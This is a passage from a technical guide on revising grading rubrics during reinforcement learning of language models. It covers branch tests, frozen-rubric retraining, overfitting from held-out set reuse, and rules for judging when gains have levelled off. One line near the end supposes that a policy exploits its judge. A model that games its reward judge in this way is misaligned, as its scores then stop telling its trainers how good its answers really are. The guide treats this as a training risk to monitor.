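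The check does not compare the policy with one trained with the old criteria still in its reward. That policy might have scored even higher on them, in which case removing them reduced the gains. Training on the remaining criteria may also have preserved the old skills. For example, a script that must explain its ending still has to include the events that lead up to it. The policy could do worse on a removed criterion that has no such overlap with the remaining ones.

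A branch test can supply the missing comparison with little extra work. If the medicine trainer wants to drop the criterion for overdose warnings, the judge can score both branches on it to measure how often each policy still gives the warning. The trainer should decide beforehand how large a fall is acceptable. If no fall is acceptable, as may be the case for a safety warning, it is simpler to keep the criterion.

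### Training again with the finished rubric

A branch test covers one change over a few steps. To find out whether a series of changes was worthwhile, researchers can freeze the final rubric and train a new policy on it from step 0. If this policy does as well as the one whose rubric changed during training, the benefit comes from the final criteria rather than the order in which they were introduced.

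Wu and colleagues ran this comparison for AMARIS, and Fan and Yoon ran it for MetaRubric, with very different results. The table shows three of the seven AMARIS benchmarks and both MetaRubric benchmarks.

| System and benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Initial rubric, frozen | Final rubric, frozen | Changing rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMARIS, GPQA-Diamond | 35.0 | 38.9 | 40.9 | 41.2 |
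| AMARIS, HealthBench | 22.7 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| AMARIS, WritingBench | 45.2 | 57.1 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| MetaRubric, HealthBench-Hard | 8.83 | 9.85 | 9.04 | 13.02 |
| MetaRubric, MMOral-OPG | 20.59 | 21.95 | 21.78 | 26.35 |

For AMARIS, switching from the frozen initial rubric to the changing one raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 2.3 points. The frozen final rubric recovered 2.0 of those points (87%). Across the seven benchmarks, it recovered between 70% and 100% of the gain.

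Fan and Yoon report that their final rubric recovered only 5.0% of the gain on HealthBench-Hard and 20.7% on MMOral-OPG. They measure the gain relative to the model before reinforcement learning, so it includes all the improvement from training, regardless of the rubric. Measured the same way, AMARIS's final rubric recovered at least 93% of the gain on every benchmark, which makes the difference between the systems even larger.

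The initial-rubric column for MetaRubric comes from an ablation that froze the criteria's wording and weights but kept other parts of the system, including its auxiliary reward. The final rubric scored slightly lower than this baseline on both benchmarks, so it recovered none of the gain from adaptation.

The two systems' starting rubrics may be part of the explanation. A language model wrote AMARIS's initial rubric after seeing one batch of answers, and the same rubric applied to every prompt in a domain. That rubric left a lot to improve, and AMARIS was free to add new criteria. For the health conversations, MetaRubric began with criteria that physicians had written for each prompt, and its revisions had to preserve the meaning of those criteria. It reworded or relabelled 45% of them, but the finished rubric covered much the same things as the original. This explanation fits the dental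 task less well, because its initial criteria came from an automatic procedure.

Fan and Yoon suggest that a rubric's weights may suit one stage of training better than another. Their system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often, so the final weights suit the errors of a policy near the end of training. A fresh model makes different errors and may get less useful guidance from those weights. The idea is plausible, but the system limits how far any weight can move and keeps essential criteria above optional ones, so the final weights can't be very unsuitable for a fresh model.

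The retraining run may also have differed in more than its rubric, because the paper describes it as training with the final rubric alone. MetaRubric normally gives credit only when an answer both contains and supports the required content. Removing these evidence checks from the full system lowered the two scores by 1.22 and 2.59 points, and freezing the initial rubric lowered them by 3.17 and 4.40. If the retraining run lacked the evidence checks and the two losses simply add up, they would total 4.39 and 6.99 points, more than the run's shortfall of 3.98 and 4.57. The final rubric could then be as good as the initial one or slightly better.

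AMARIS provides the firmer evidence, because training with its frozen final rubric beat training with the frozen initial one on all seven benchmarks, across four separately trained domains. A trainer with a similar shared rubric could start the next run with the finished version and skip revising it. Changing the rubric during the run added little beyond that, but the revisions were still useful because 400 steps of them produced the final rubric.

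If the MetaRubric result holds up over several seeds, it supports starting the next run with the original rubric and adapting it again. It is at least a reason to try a finished rubric on a short run before relying on it.

Neither comparison shows whether a trainer at step 300 should stop changing the rubric, because both used the final rubric from step 0, on a model that had never trained on the earlier versions. A branch test fits this decision better. It continues training from the step-300 checkpoint in two branches, one with the reviser still running and the other with the current rubric fixed.

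### Choosing a test

| Test | Question it answers | Main cost | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrade one recorded group | Does the change alter the rewards in the intended direction? | Eight more gradings | Whether the right answers lost points |
| Regrade answers with human marks | Are the marks more accurate, and which correct ones does the change spoil? | At least 62 marked answers under the limits above | Whether the policy learns more |
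| Branch from one checkpoint | Does this change improve this policy over the next 20 or so steps? | About 20 extra steps per pair, plus evaluations | Whether the lead lasts or would appear in another run |
| Retrain with the final rubric frozen | Are the finished criteria enough without the changes along the way? | A full run for each seed | Which of the changes mattered |

Regrading is easy enough to do for every rubric change, and it works best for screening out bad changes before training. Suppose the medicine trainer wants to add a criterion for saying when to call a doctor. A pharmacist marks a hundred saved answers, and the judge grades them with the new criterion. If the judge gives credit for vague phrases such as "seek help if needed", the trainer can fix the criterion's wording before training the model.

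A branch test is worth running when a change affects many prompts, removes something important, or sets a pattern that the reviser will repeat. Before starting one, the trainer should compare the gain they hope for with the smallest difference the held-out set can reliably detect, which was about 0.06 with 81 prompts in the earlier example. If the new criterion is likely to raise the held-out score by only 0.01, a single branch test will almost certainly be inconclusive. The trainer then has to decide based on the regrading evidence and whether the change fixes a confirmed fault. If it doesn't fix one, keeping the old rubric is safer.

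Retraining with the frozen final rubric can't guide the run that produced that rubric, because the run has already finished. For AMARIS, retraining takes roughly another 76 hours on four GPUs per seed. It makes sense for a team that expects to train many similar policies and wants to know whether each one needs a reviser.

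## Using the same held-out set many times

After a branch test, the trainer keeps the rubric whose policy scored higher on the held-out set. The policy never trains on the held-out prompts, but its rubric was chosen for how well it worked on them.

Suppose the medicine trainer's held-out set happens to contain too many questions about missed doses. A change that improves advice on missed doses but slightly worsens advice on drug interactions will raise the score, so the trainer accepts it. Each decision to accept or reject a change passes a little information about the set into the rubric, and from there into the policy. After a dozen such decisions, the rubric favours whatever the set over-represents, even if nobody has read the questions. The held-out score then rises by more than the policy's performance on new questions. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, because each choice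 adapts to earlier results from the same data.

### Fifty useless changes

Suppose the reviser proposes 50 changes that have no effect, and the trainer accepts any change whose measured gain is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero (the one-sided 5% significance level). On average, the trainer accepts 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 of them. If the tests are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%.

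Useless changes that pass the test will also appear to help substantially, with an average measured gain of about 2.1 standard errors. On the 81-prompt set from the earlier example, where the standard error is 0.022, that is about 0.046 per change. The trainer would record a total gain of about 0.11 from the accepted changes, even though all of it was noise.

If the trainer also tests ten changes that do help, each with an 80% chance of passing, it will accept on average eight of those and 2.5 useless ones. Roughly a quarter of the accepted changes will then do nothing.

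### The best of ten checkpoints

Choosing a checkpoint by its held-out score causes a similar bias. If ten checkpoints are equally good and the noise in their scores is independent, the highest score will be about 1.54 standard errors above the true value on average. Keeping that checkpoint does no harm, but its score overstates its quality. A 400-step run evaluated every ten steps has 40 checkpoints, which raises the average overstatement to 2.16 standard errors.

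In practice the noise is correlated, because all the checkpoints answer the same prompts. An easy set of prompts raises every score and doesn't help any one checkpoint win. If the noise in any two scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected inflation is

$$c_k \times SE \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $SE$ is the standard error of one score and $c_k$ depends on the number of checkpoints.

| Correlation of the noise | Best of 10 ($c_k$ = 1.54) | Best of 40 ($c_k$ = 2.16) |
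|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 SE | 2.16 SE |
| 0.5 | 1.09 SE | 1.53 SE |
| 0.9 | 0.49 SE | 0.68 SE |

Even quite different models share a lot of noise. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas independent mistakes would have given 62%. At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, that implies a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the inflation for the best of ten to about one standard error. Checkpoints from one run are probably more alike than these classifiers, although random sampling of their responses adds independent noise.

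The trainer doesn't need to estimate the correlation, because the standard error of a paired difference already reflects it. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints inflates its score by about 1.09 paired standard errors. On the 81-prompt set that is 0.024, most of the 0.03 rise that the medicine trainer was trying to interpret. Correlation reduces only the bias from choosing, so if the prompts are unusually easy, all ten scores are still too high.

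### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how much reusing a held-out set can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random features each and put half in a training set and half in a held-out set. They labeled every example by coin flip, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They then kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was large enough in each, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set because they had used that set both to choose the features and to test the classifier.

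Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls what the analyst learns from the holdout set. Here, each query would be for a checkpoint's average score under the frozen criteria.

1. Compute the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. Compare the gap between them with a threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, return the training average. The analyst learns only that the two averages are close.
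4. If the gap is larger, return the holdout average with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

With high probability, every answer lies within a chosen tolerance of the true average until the analyst has overfitted as many times as the budget allows. This holds no matter how the analyst uses earlier answers to choose later queries, because the noise hides the influence of any single holdout example and so prevents the analyst from tailoring a model to those examples.

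A few hundred prompts are too few for the guarantee. For 50 queries, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the published formula requires about 1.3 million holdout examples, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the settings from their proof for direct use, and looser settings prevented the overfitting in their experiment with 10,000 holdout examples. But the looser settings included a threshold of 0.04, so answers may be off by that much, which is too imprecise for a medicine trainer who wants to detect a gain of 0.03.

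A second algorithm in the same paper, SparseValidate, fits the trainer's problem better. It answers each query with yes or no, and it stops after a fixed number of queries or a fixed number of yeses. Suppose the trainer will test at most 50 changes and stop after accepting three. The reviser's next proposal can depend on the record of earlier answers, but the limit on acceptances also limits the number of possible records. The paper's counting method gives at most 20,876 records before the fiftieth decision. The totals for all 50 decisions add up to about 272,000 changes that the reviser could ever propose.

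If each useless change has a chance of at most 0.05/272,000 of passing, the chance that at least one passes is at most 5%. Meeting this limit raises the threshold from 1.645 standard errors to about 5.1. With 300 prompts and a paired SD of 0.20, the trainer would accept only measured gains above about 0.059. This is strict, but large improvements could still pass. Both thresholds are rough because the normal approximation is unreliable for such rare events.

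### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in machine-learning competitions, such as those on Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The paper's algorithm reports a new score only when it clearly beats the old one.

1. Score the new submission on the held-out data.
2. Compare the result with the best score reported so far.
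3. If it is better by more than a set margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin, report it and make it the new best.
4. Otherwise, report the old best again.

A submission that falls just short gets the same answer as one that fails badly, so entrants can't learn from small fluctuations in the score. The reported best score is guaranteed to stay close to the true score of the best submission so far, however entrants use the feedback. The worst-case error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions $k$, while on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with $\sqrt{k}$.

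Blum and Hardt use an attack to show the ordinary leaderboard's weakness. The attacker submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above half, and takes a majority vote among them. Each of these submissions carries a little information about the hidden answers, and the vote combines it. In their simulation with 4,000 hidden labels, the vote scored far above chance on the leaderboard but no better than chance on other data. The Ladder kept this gap small. A reviser that keeps many rubric changes with tiny, lucky gains could overfit the held-out set in the same way by accident.

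The formal guarantee is too loose to be useful for a small set. With 300 prompts and 50 submissions, it allows an error of almost 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.05 would take roughly 260,000 prompts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the required sample grows with the inverse cube of the allowed error, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. The required sample also grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls.

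The algorithm is still easy to use, because Blum and Hardt give a version with no settings to choose. Its margin is one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best. On the 81-prompt set, the trainer would see a new score only after a gain of more than 0.022. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic, since it corresponds to a lenient significance level of about 15% and doesn't correct for repeated testing. With a margin of two standard errors, the trainer would see fewer lucky scores but would also miss the medicine policy's gain of 0.03.

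### Why reuse often does less harm than theory allows

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years with surprisingly little overfitting. Mania and colleagues describe replications in which other researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell on the new sets, but models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. If reuse had produced most of the apparent progress, the newer models should no longer have outperformed the older ones on the new sets.

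The evidence from Kaggle is mixed. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork et al., 2014) reports that final scores on unused data often revealed significant overfitting to the public leaderboard. But *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a later study of a hundred competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The later study is more systematic, though a small average effect doesn't rule out serious overfitting in some competitions.

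Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they drew 30 random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and trained a model with each. They then compared the combination that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on a separate validation set. Choosing on the test set inflated the score on every benchmark. But on CIFAR-10, it made no difference to the score in 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods chose the same combination. On MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases, it made no difference in 13% of runs.

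In 20 of 24 model-benchmark pairs, the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Model rankings barely changed when every model had the same advantage. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) similarly finds no overfitting of this kind, which it calls overtuning, in about 60% of tuning runs.

Several things probably limit the harm from reuse. Similar models share most of their noise, as the checkpoint example showed. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether a model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that a test with many possible answers per question is harder to overfit than one with two.

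This is only limited reassurance for someone training with rubrics. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, while the held-out sets in this field have a few hundred prompts. Fregonara and colleagues also drew their settings at random, so they measured the bias from choosing the best of a fixed list. The bias could be larger when a reviser writes each proposal in response to earlier verdicts. Comparing the inflation with the noise between runs can also mislead, because noise averages out over repeated runs but this bias, which is always upward, does not.

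### Fresh prompts for each decision

The safest remedy is to test each change on prompts that weren't used in any earlier decision. *RubricWorld*, for example, reserves 1,500 answers for acceptance tests on its essay task and gives each round its own subset, fixed in advance.

Fresh answers make each test valid, but they don't limit the errors over a series of tests. The guarantee in *RubricWorld* covers one edit at a time. If each accepted edit has a 5% risk of a wrong bound, the expected number of wrong bounds in twenty accepted edits is up to one. To cover the whole series, the trainer also has to divide the total allowed risk of error among the rounds.

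The paper works out how many answers this takes when an edit has to pass four checks. A single edit needs at least 73, even if it makes no mistakes. If five edits share a 5% budget, each needs at least 99, or 495 in total. By the same formula, the pool of 1,500 could support at most 12 rounds under a shared budget. The paper also follows some runs for 100 rounds, but dividing the pool among that many would leave 15 answers per round, too few for any edit to pass.

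Splitting the held-out set reduces precision even more when the set is used to score a policy. With 300 prompts and a paired SD of 0.20, the minimum detectable difference is about 0.03. Splitting the prompts into ten subsets of 30 raises it to about 0.10. With 50 decisions, each would get only six prompts, and a change would need a measured gain of about 0.25 to pass at the 0.1% level. Reusing all 300 prompts under the SparseValidate rule required a gain of only 0.059. Fresh subsets therefore suit a few important decisions, such as branch tests of major rubric changes, while reusing the full set with a strict threshold and yes-or-no answers suits a long series of decisions.

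### Error budgets and repeated looks

If ten decisions share a 5% budget evenly, each gets 0.5%, which raises the one-sided threshold from 1.645 to 2.58 standard errors. If the trainer doesn't know how many decisions there will be, decision number $i$ can have

$$\alpha_i = \frac{0.05}{i(i+1)}$$

The first decision gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%, and the total never exceeds 5%. Most of that 5% goes to the early decisions, so the trainer shouldn't use them on minor wording changes.

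Testing repeatedly can also cause false positives within a single decision. Suppose the trainer scores a policy trained with a new rubric on one batch of prompts, checks for significance, adds another batch if the result isn't significant, and checks again. With five equal batches and an ordinary 5% test after each, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. Sequential tests account for the repeated checks.

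One simple version treats the comparison as a series of bets. The trainer starts with a stake of 1 and takes new prompts in random order. The stake grows by 20% each time the new policy beats the old one on a prompt, shrinks by 20% each time it loses, and stays the same after a tie. If the new policy is no more likely to win than to lose, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The trainer can therefore check the stake after every prompt and accept the change as soon as it reaches 20.

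Adopting the new rubric takes about 150 untied prompts on average if the new policy wins 60% of them, and about 40 if it wins 75%. If the prompts run out first, the old rubric stays. To give each of ten decisions a 0.5% share of the budget, the trainer would wait for the stake to reach 200 instead. The test counts wins but ignores their size. It also assumes the prompts are unrelated, so several questions about one drug should count as a single bet. The prompts can't be reused, so the next rubric change needs new ones.

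### A final set that the trainer opens once

The final test set stays independent only if the trainer fixes the checkpoint, the criteria and the analysis before opening it. If the trainer adjusts the rubric after a disappointing result, the set becomes another held-out set. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets and turning each into a validation set after its round of testing. A team that trains one medicine policy after another could use each run's final set to monitor the next run, and collect a new final set for each run.

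The trainer can also choose the checkpoint by a rule that ignores scores. Wu and colleagues save an AMARIS checkpoint every 50 steps, which gives eight in a 400-step run, and test the last one. Repeated evaluations on GPQA-Diamond had an SD of 0.95 points, so if all eight checkpoints were equally good, evaluating each once and reporting the best score would have added about 1.4 points from response noise alone. However, the last checkpoint may not be the best if the policy gets worse late in training.

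## Deciding that gains have levelled off

A held-out score seldom stops rising at a clear point. The gains shrink until they are too small to distinguish from noise, and the trainer has to decide whether more training is worthwhile. Someone judging the curve by eye can find a plateau almost anywhere, so the trainer should write down a stopping rule before the run starts.

A complete rule has four parts. The first is the smallest gain that matters, which depends on costs, not noise. The medicine trainer might decide that another 50 steps are worth running only if they raise the held-out score by at least 0.03. The second is the window, the stretch of training over which the trainer measures the gain, here 50 steps. The third is patience, the number of successive checks that must agree before anyone acts. The fourth is the action to take. If the rule doesn't specify one, one person might respond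 to a flat stretch by stopping the run and another by rewriting the rubric.

### Rules borrowed from early stopping

Stopping rules of this kind are much older than language models. When a small neural network trains on labelled examples, its error on those examples keeps falling, but its error on separate validation examples eventually rises as the network overfits. Early stopping ends training near the lowest validation error.

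The point where gains level off is hard to find on real validation error curves. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows a curve with 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The lowest error came at epoch 205. Training until epoch 400 instead of stopping soon after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, took about seven times as long and reduced the validation error by 1.1%.

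Prechelt compared three families of rules. The first uses the generalisation loss, the percentage by which the current validation error $E_{va}$ exceeds the lowest so far, $E_{opt}$:

$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E_{va}(t)}{E_{opt}(t)} - 1\right)$$

A GL rule stops training when this loss passes a threshold. A PQ rule first divides the loss by a measure of recent training progress, because a network whose training error is still changing quickly may yet recover. That measure is

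$$P_k(t) = 1000\left(\frac{\text{mean training error over the last } k \text{ epochs}}{\text{lowest training error over the same epochs}} - 1\right)$$

A UP rule stops training once the validation error has risen over several successive five-epoch strips, regardless of how large the increases are. All three rules keep the weights with the lowest validation error.

Over 1,296 training runs, the slowest stopping rules reduced test error by about 4% compared with the fastest, but took about four times as long. The fastest rules matched the run's best result about 60% of the time, and the slowest 75% to 80%. The journal version, *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998), recommends waiting for three, four or six successive rises in validation error as the best compromise for a single run.

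These rules mostly detect a score that is getting worse, not one that has levelled off, and their thresholds don't suit a small rubric-scored set. If the medicine policy's best score is 0.73, its "error" is 0.27, and a 5% generalisation loss is a drop of 0.0135. On the 81-prompt set, where a paired difference has a standard error of 0.022, an equally good checkpoint would score at least that much lower about 27% of the time.

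### Three ways to judge the gain

The simplest modern rule counts evaluations since the best score. Software documentation hosted by JuliaHub describes a version that, by default, stops after six checks without a new lowest loss. The rule is easy to run, but when it stops depends heavily on how lucky the best score was.

Stopping after three evaluations without a new best score often ends runs that are still improving. Suppose the policy is gaining 0.03 per 50 steps, or 0.006 per evaluation, and each score on the 81-prompt set has independent noise with an SD of 0.016. If the best score so far equals the policy's true score at that point, the chance that the next three evaluations all fall below it is about 1%. If the best score was 1.5 SDs too high, the chance is 43%, and the best of several noisy scores usually is too high. The rule can also keep a run going after gains have levelled off,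 because beating the best score by 0.001 restarts the count.

A fitted slope uses every evaluation in the window. The trainer fits a straight line to each prompt's scores, converts the slope into a gain over 50 steps, and averages these gains across prompts. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the gains divided by the square root of the number of prompts, with the usual correction for prompts that share a source. The scatter of the average scores around a single line can't replace this standard error, because it doesn't show how much the gains vary between prompts.

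With six evaluations over 50 steps and independent noise, fitting a line gives an estimate of the gain with a standard error about 15% smaller than comparing the first and last scores. Doubling the window to 100 steps cuts the standard error of the gain per 50 steps by a further 60%. But if gains are slowing, a longer window includes earlier, faster gains and overstates the current rate.

Either way of measuring the gain still needs a rule for interpreting it. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no gain and looks for evidence of one. An equivalence test, in the one-sided form that suits this decision, assumes that the gain is still large enough to matter and looks for evidence that it isn't. If $\hat g$ is the measured gain and $m$ is the smallest gain that matters, the trainer declares a plateau only when

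$$\hat g + 1.645 \times SE < m$$

Suppose the score rose by 0.005 between the first and last evaluations of the last 50 steps, with a paired SD of 0.20. With 300 prompts, the upper bound on the gain is 0.024, which is below 0.03, so the policy has reached a plateau by this rule. With 81 prompts, the bound is 0.042, so the policy could still be gaining at a worthwhile rate.

The ordinary test finds no significant gain in either case. On the 81-prompt set, that result is little evidence of a plateau, because a gain of 0.03 is only half the minimum detectable difference and, as calculated earlier, would usually go undetected. A trainer who treats every non-significant result as a plateau will stop most runs that are still improving at the rate the trainer considered enough to justify more training.

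With these figures, if the true gain is zero, the trainer needs about 275 prompts for an 80% chance of confirming a plateau. With 81 prompts, the smallest gain that matters would have to be at least 0.055 for the same chance. When the upper bound is above $m$ and the lower bound is below zero, the result is undecided, and the trainer should collect more responses or keep training. Requiring two successive checks to agree gives some protection against a chance result, but less than it seems to, because the two windows share most of their scores.

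### Reading real curves

None of the runs in this part revised a rubric during training. In the simplest, answers to 1,319 school maths problems were marked right or wrong. Verma reports accuracy of 93.0% at step 50, 94.62% at steps 100 and 150, 94.54% at step 200 and 94.85% at step 250, and concludes that the run should have stopped earlier. The model got only three more problems right at step 250 than at step 100. If those two checkpoints disagreed on 2% of the problems, the upper bound on the gain is 0.9 points. That supports Verma's conclusion if a gain of less than a point does not justify 150 more steps.

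The Wnuan run is harder to judge.

| Updates | Validation accuracy at the end | Gain | Gain per 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 75.39% | 17.03 points | 17.03 |
| 100 to 200 | 77.40% | 2.01 points | 2.01 |
| 200 to 327 | 78.00% | 0.60 points | 0.47 |

Shi and colleagues stopped at update 327 because the gains were shrinking and because of their compute budget. Both are reasonable grounds, but the researchers don't state the smallest gain they would consider worthwhile or give an error bar for the curve. If the curve is based on 900 questions, the size of their development set, and the paired SD is 30 points, the upper bound on the last gain is about 2.2 points. A trainer who needs at least 3 points from another 127 updates could stop, but one who would accept a single point could not yet tell whether to continue.

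A further round of training, with a different way of choosing prompts, barely changed the share of acceptable answers, which went from 91.51% to 91.37%. But the share of answers with unsupported facts rose from 15.70% to 20.93%. Training past a plateau can therefore make a model worse as well as waste money.

The third curve, from *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), turns downwards. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow complicated instructions, with a language model scoring each answer against criteria written by experts. They evaluated it on 81 validation prompts every five steps. The score started at 0.756, peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. They chose step 25 after seeing the curve and say that this choice "was not a prespecified early-stopping rule".

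The reported effect size implies a paired SD of about 0.15, so the standard error is about 0.017. The peak gain of 0.039 is a little over two standard errors, before correcting for the choice of the best of ten checkpoints. With newly sampled answers and a second judge, the gain was 0.023 and not significant. The later fall of 0.166 is about ten standard errors if the spread stayed similar, so the decline is much better established than the improvement. These data are not precise enough to determine whether step 20 or step 30 was really worse than step 25.

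A rule that stops after three evaluations without a new best would have ended this run by step 40 at the latest. The training score was also falling, from an average of 0.825 in the third epoch to 0.698 in the fifth, so the policy was not gaining reward as held-out quality fell. After a clear fall, a plateau rule should pause the run and go back to an earlier checkpoint without waiting for the full window of evaluations.

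A run with a changing rubric can use the same method of first deciding how large a gain is worthwhile, comparing that gain with the noise, and allowing for a decline, but it can't use the same step counts. A plateau under a fixed rubric may also end when the rubric changes, so the run shouldn't automatically be stopped at a plateau.

### A flat score and a flat lead

A policy's score can keep rising after an intervention has stopped contributing, so the trainer also needs to track the policy's lead over a run without the intervention:

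$$L(t) = S_{\text{with}}(t) - S_{\text{without}}(t)$$

The score $S_{\text{with}}$ helps to decide whether to go on training. The lead $L$ helps to decide whether to go on changing the rubric.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed this with a different intervention in *RELAY*. They trained a small model on medical questions with GRPO and unchanging rubrics, and added a second training signal from a teacher, a frozen copy of the original model that can read the rubric. At each point in the small model's answer, the teacher gives probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), and the small model learns to match them. This is called distillation.

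On 2,240 validation questions, the policy with the teacher had a 2.9-point lead over ordinary GRPO by step 110, and the lead grew no further through step 200. Both policies were still improving. Ordinary GRPO had gained at most 5.6 points in its first 200 steps and had gained 9.8 by step 370. Someone who watched only the rising score of the policy with the teacher would have had no reason to remove the teacher.

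Zheng and colleagues then split the run at step 200 into four branches. The gains below are measured from the average score over steps 160–200 to the average over steps 360–390.

| Branch from step 200 | Later gain in points |
|---|---|
| Teacher removed | 5.06 |
| Teacher's influence cut to 30% | 4.11 |
| Teacher replaced by a copy of the current policy | 3.76 |
| Teacher kept unchanged | 2.88 |

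All four branches improved, but the one without a teacher improved most. By this stage, the teacher was limiting the policy's improvement, which the flat lead alone could not have shown. The advantage of removing the teacher took time to appear. Over steps 210–260, the four branches were within 0.8 points of each other, and the one with the weakened teacher was slightly ahead. Each branch ran only once, so the size of the final gaps is uncertain.

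In normal use, tracking the lead would require a second run, so Zheng and colleagues watch the distillation loss, which training records anyway. Their plateau rule compares the average loss over a 20-step window with the average over the previous 20 steps. When the relative decrease stays below a minimum of 5% for five successive comparisons (the rule's patience), the system removes the teacher and continues with GRPO alone. The system can't make this switch before step 60 and must make it after step 199.

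The window and the 5% tolerance were chosen by replaying the records of one run, and the rule was then applied unchanged to three others. It fired between steps 122 and 171 in the four runs. With a 10-step window, it would have fired between steps 60 and 111, and with a 3% tolerance, it would not have fired in three of the four. The exact step mattered less than these shifts suggest. On the medical test, removing the teacher at step 140, 171 or 200 gave scores of 45.81, 46.77 and 46.38, compared with 44.17 for keeping it throughout.

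A rubric reviser produces no such loss, so the trainer has to measure the lead. *EvoRubric* (2026) plots the necessary curves for medical questions, scoring an evolving-rubric policy and a static-rubric policy under the same fixed base rubrics. The comparison has the right form, but the static policy also trains on those base rubrics, so they are not an independent measure. In the *RARE* branch test, the lead was still growing when the test ended at step 20, so the test doesn't show when a revision stops helping.

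A control run from step 0 shows the combined effect of all the rubric changes so far. To decide about the next stretch of training, the trainer needs the branch test described earlier, with the rubric frozen in one branch.

| | Lead still growing | Lead no longer growing |
|---|---|---|
| Score rising | Continue, with the reviser on | Freeze the rubric and keep training |
| Score flat | Keep the reviser on, because the policy with the frozen rubric is getting worse | Find the cause, test one targeted change, and stop if it doesn't help |

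The rubric need not stay frozen. RELAY's teacher never changes, but a reviser may become useful again if the policy starts exploiting the judge in a new way.

### Why a score goes flat

Five causes produce the same flat line, and they call for different responses.

| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise hides a gain | Calculate the upper bound on the gain | The bound is above the smallest gain that matters |
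| The fixed criteria have reached their ceiling | Score a much stronger model on them | It scores about the same as the policy |
| Gains and losses cancel | Compare checkpoints by criterion and by type of prompt | Some rise clearly while others fall |
| The training rubric is saturated | Count groups in which every rollout gets the same reward | Many groups tie, mostly near full marks |
| The policy is at its limit | Sample many answers per prompt and have the reference judge rescore the best | The best answers are hardly better than the average ones |

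The first check is whether noise in the scores could explain the apparent plateau, because the other checks assume the plateau is real. If the model already gets the maximum score on the fixed criteria, it may still be improving in ways those criteria can't measure. Blind comparisons of answers from an earlier and a later checkpoint can detect this improvement. The trainer can then start a second series of scores, based on harder criteria, without changing the first.

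An average can hide large opposing changes. Wnuan's loss of 6.5 points in instruction following lowered the average of three public benchmarks by only 1.2, because the other two rose. In Rao and Callison-Burch's second evaluation, results improved on 25 prompts, got worse on 18 and stayed the same on 38. Some of those changes are random variation in the answers. The trainer can estimate how many by evaluating one checkpoint twice and counting the prompts whose results change.

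The meaning of a tied group depends on the score at which it ties. Before training, 10.9% of the groups in RELAY's medical data were tied, and two thirds of those were at zero. Harder criteria would not help with the groups at zero, because the policy already fails the existing ones. Ties near full marks suggest a saturated rubric, and the trainer should confirm them on new rollouts before replacing any criteria.

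The hardest cause of a plateau to establish is that the policy has reached its limit, and trainers can easily diagnose this too soon. Shi and colleagues trained copies of one model on different sets of questions. Between updates 50 and 100, the share of acceptable answers fell from 86.99% to 86.28% for the copy trained on the full set, but rose from 83.73% to 89.39% for the copy trained only on questions the original model had got wrong. The model had not reached its limit, even though the first copy had stopped improving on its training questions.

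Another check is to show the policy the criteria and see whether it can meet them. RELAY's teacher scored 90.5 with the rubric in its prompt, while the policy scored 40.4 without it at step 140. A gap like this shows that the model can write much better answers when it knows what to include. But the gap overstates what training could achieve, because a medical rubric often contains the facts the answer needs.

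### From raw scores to a decision

In this invented run, the medicine trainer has 300 held-out prompts and evaluates the policy every ten steps. Before step 0, the trainer sets the smallest worthwhile gain at 0.03 per 50 steps. If the slope fitted to the last six evaluations is below that at two successive checks, the trainer pauses the run and looks for the cause.

The scores from step 100 to step 140 are 0.702, 0.711, 0.716, 0.724 and 0.727. The standard error of the fitted gain, corrected for questions about the same drug, is about 0.010, so the upper bound is 0.016 above the estimate.

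| Step | Held-out score | Fitted gain over the last 50 steps | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.733 | 0.030 | 0.046 | Rising |
| 160 | 0.731 | 0.022 | 0.038 | Rising |
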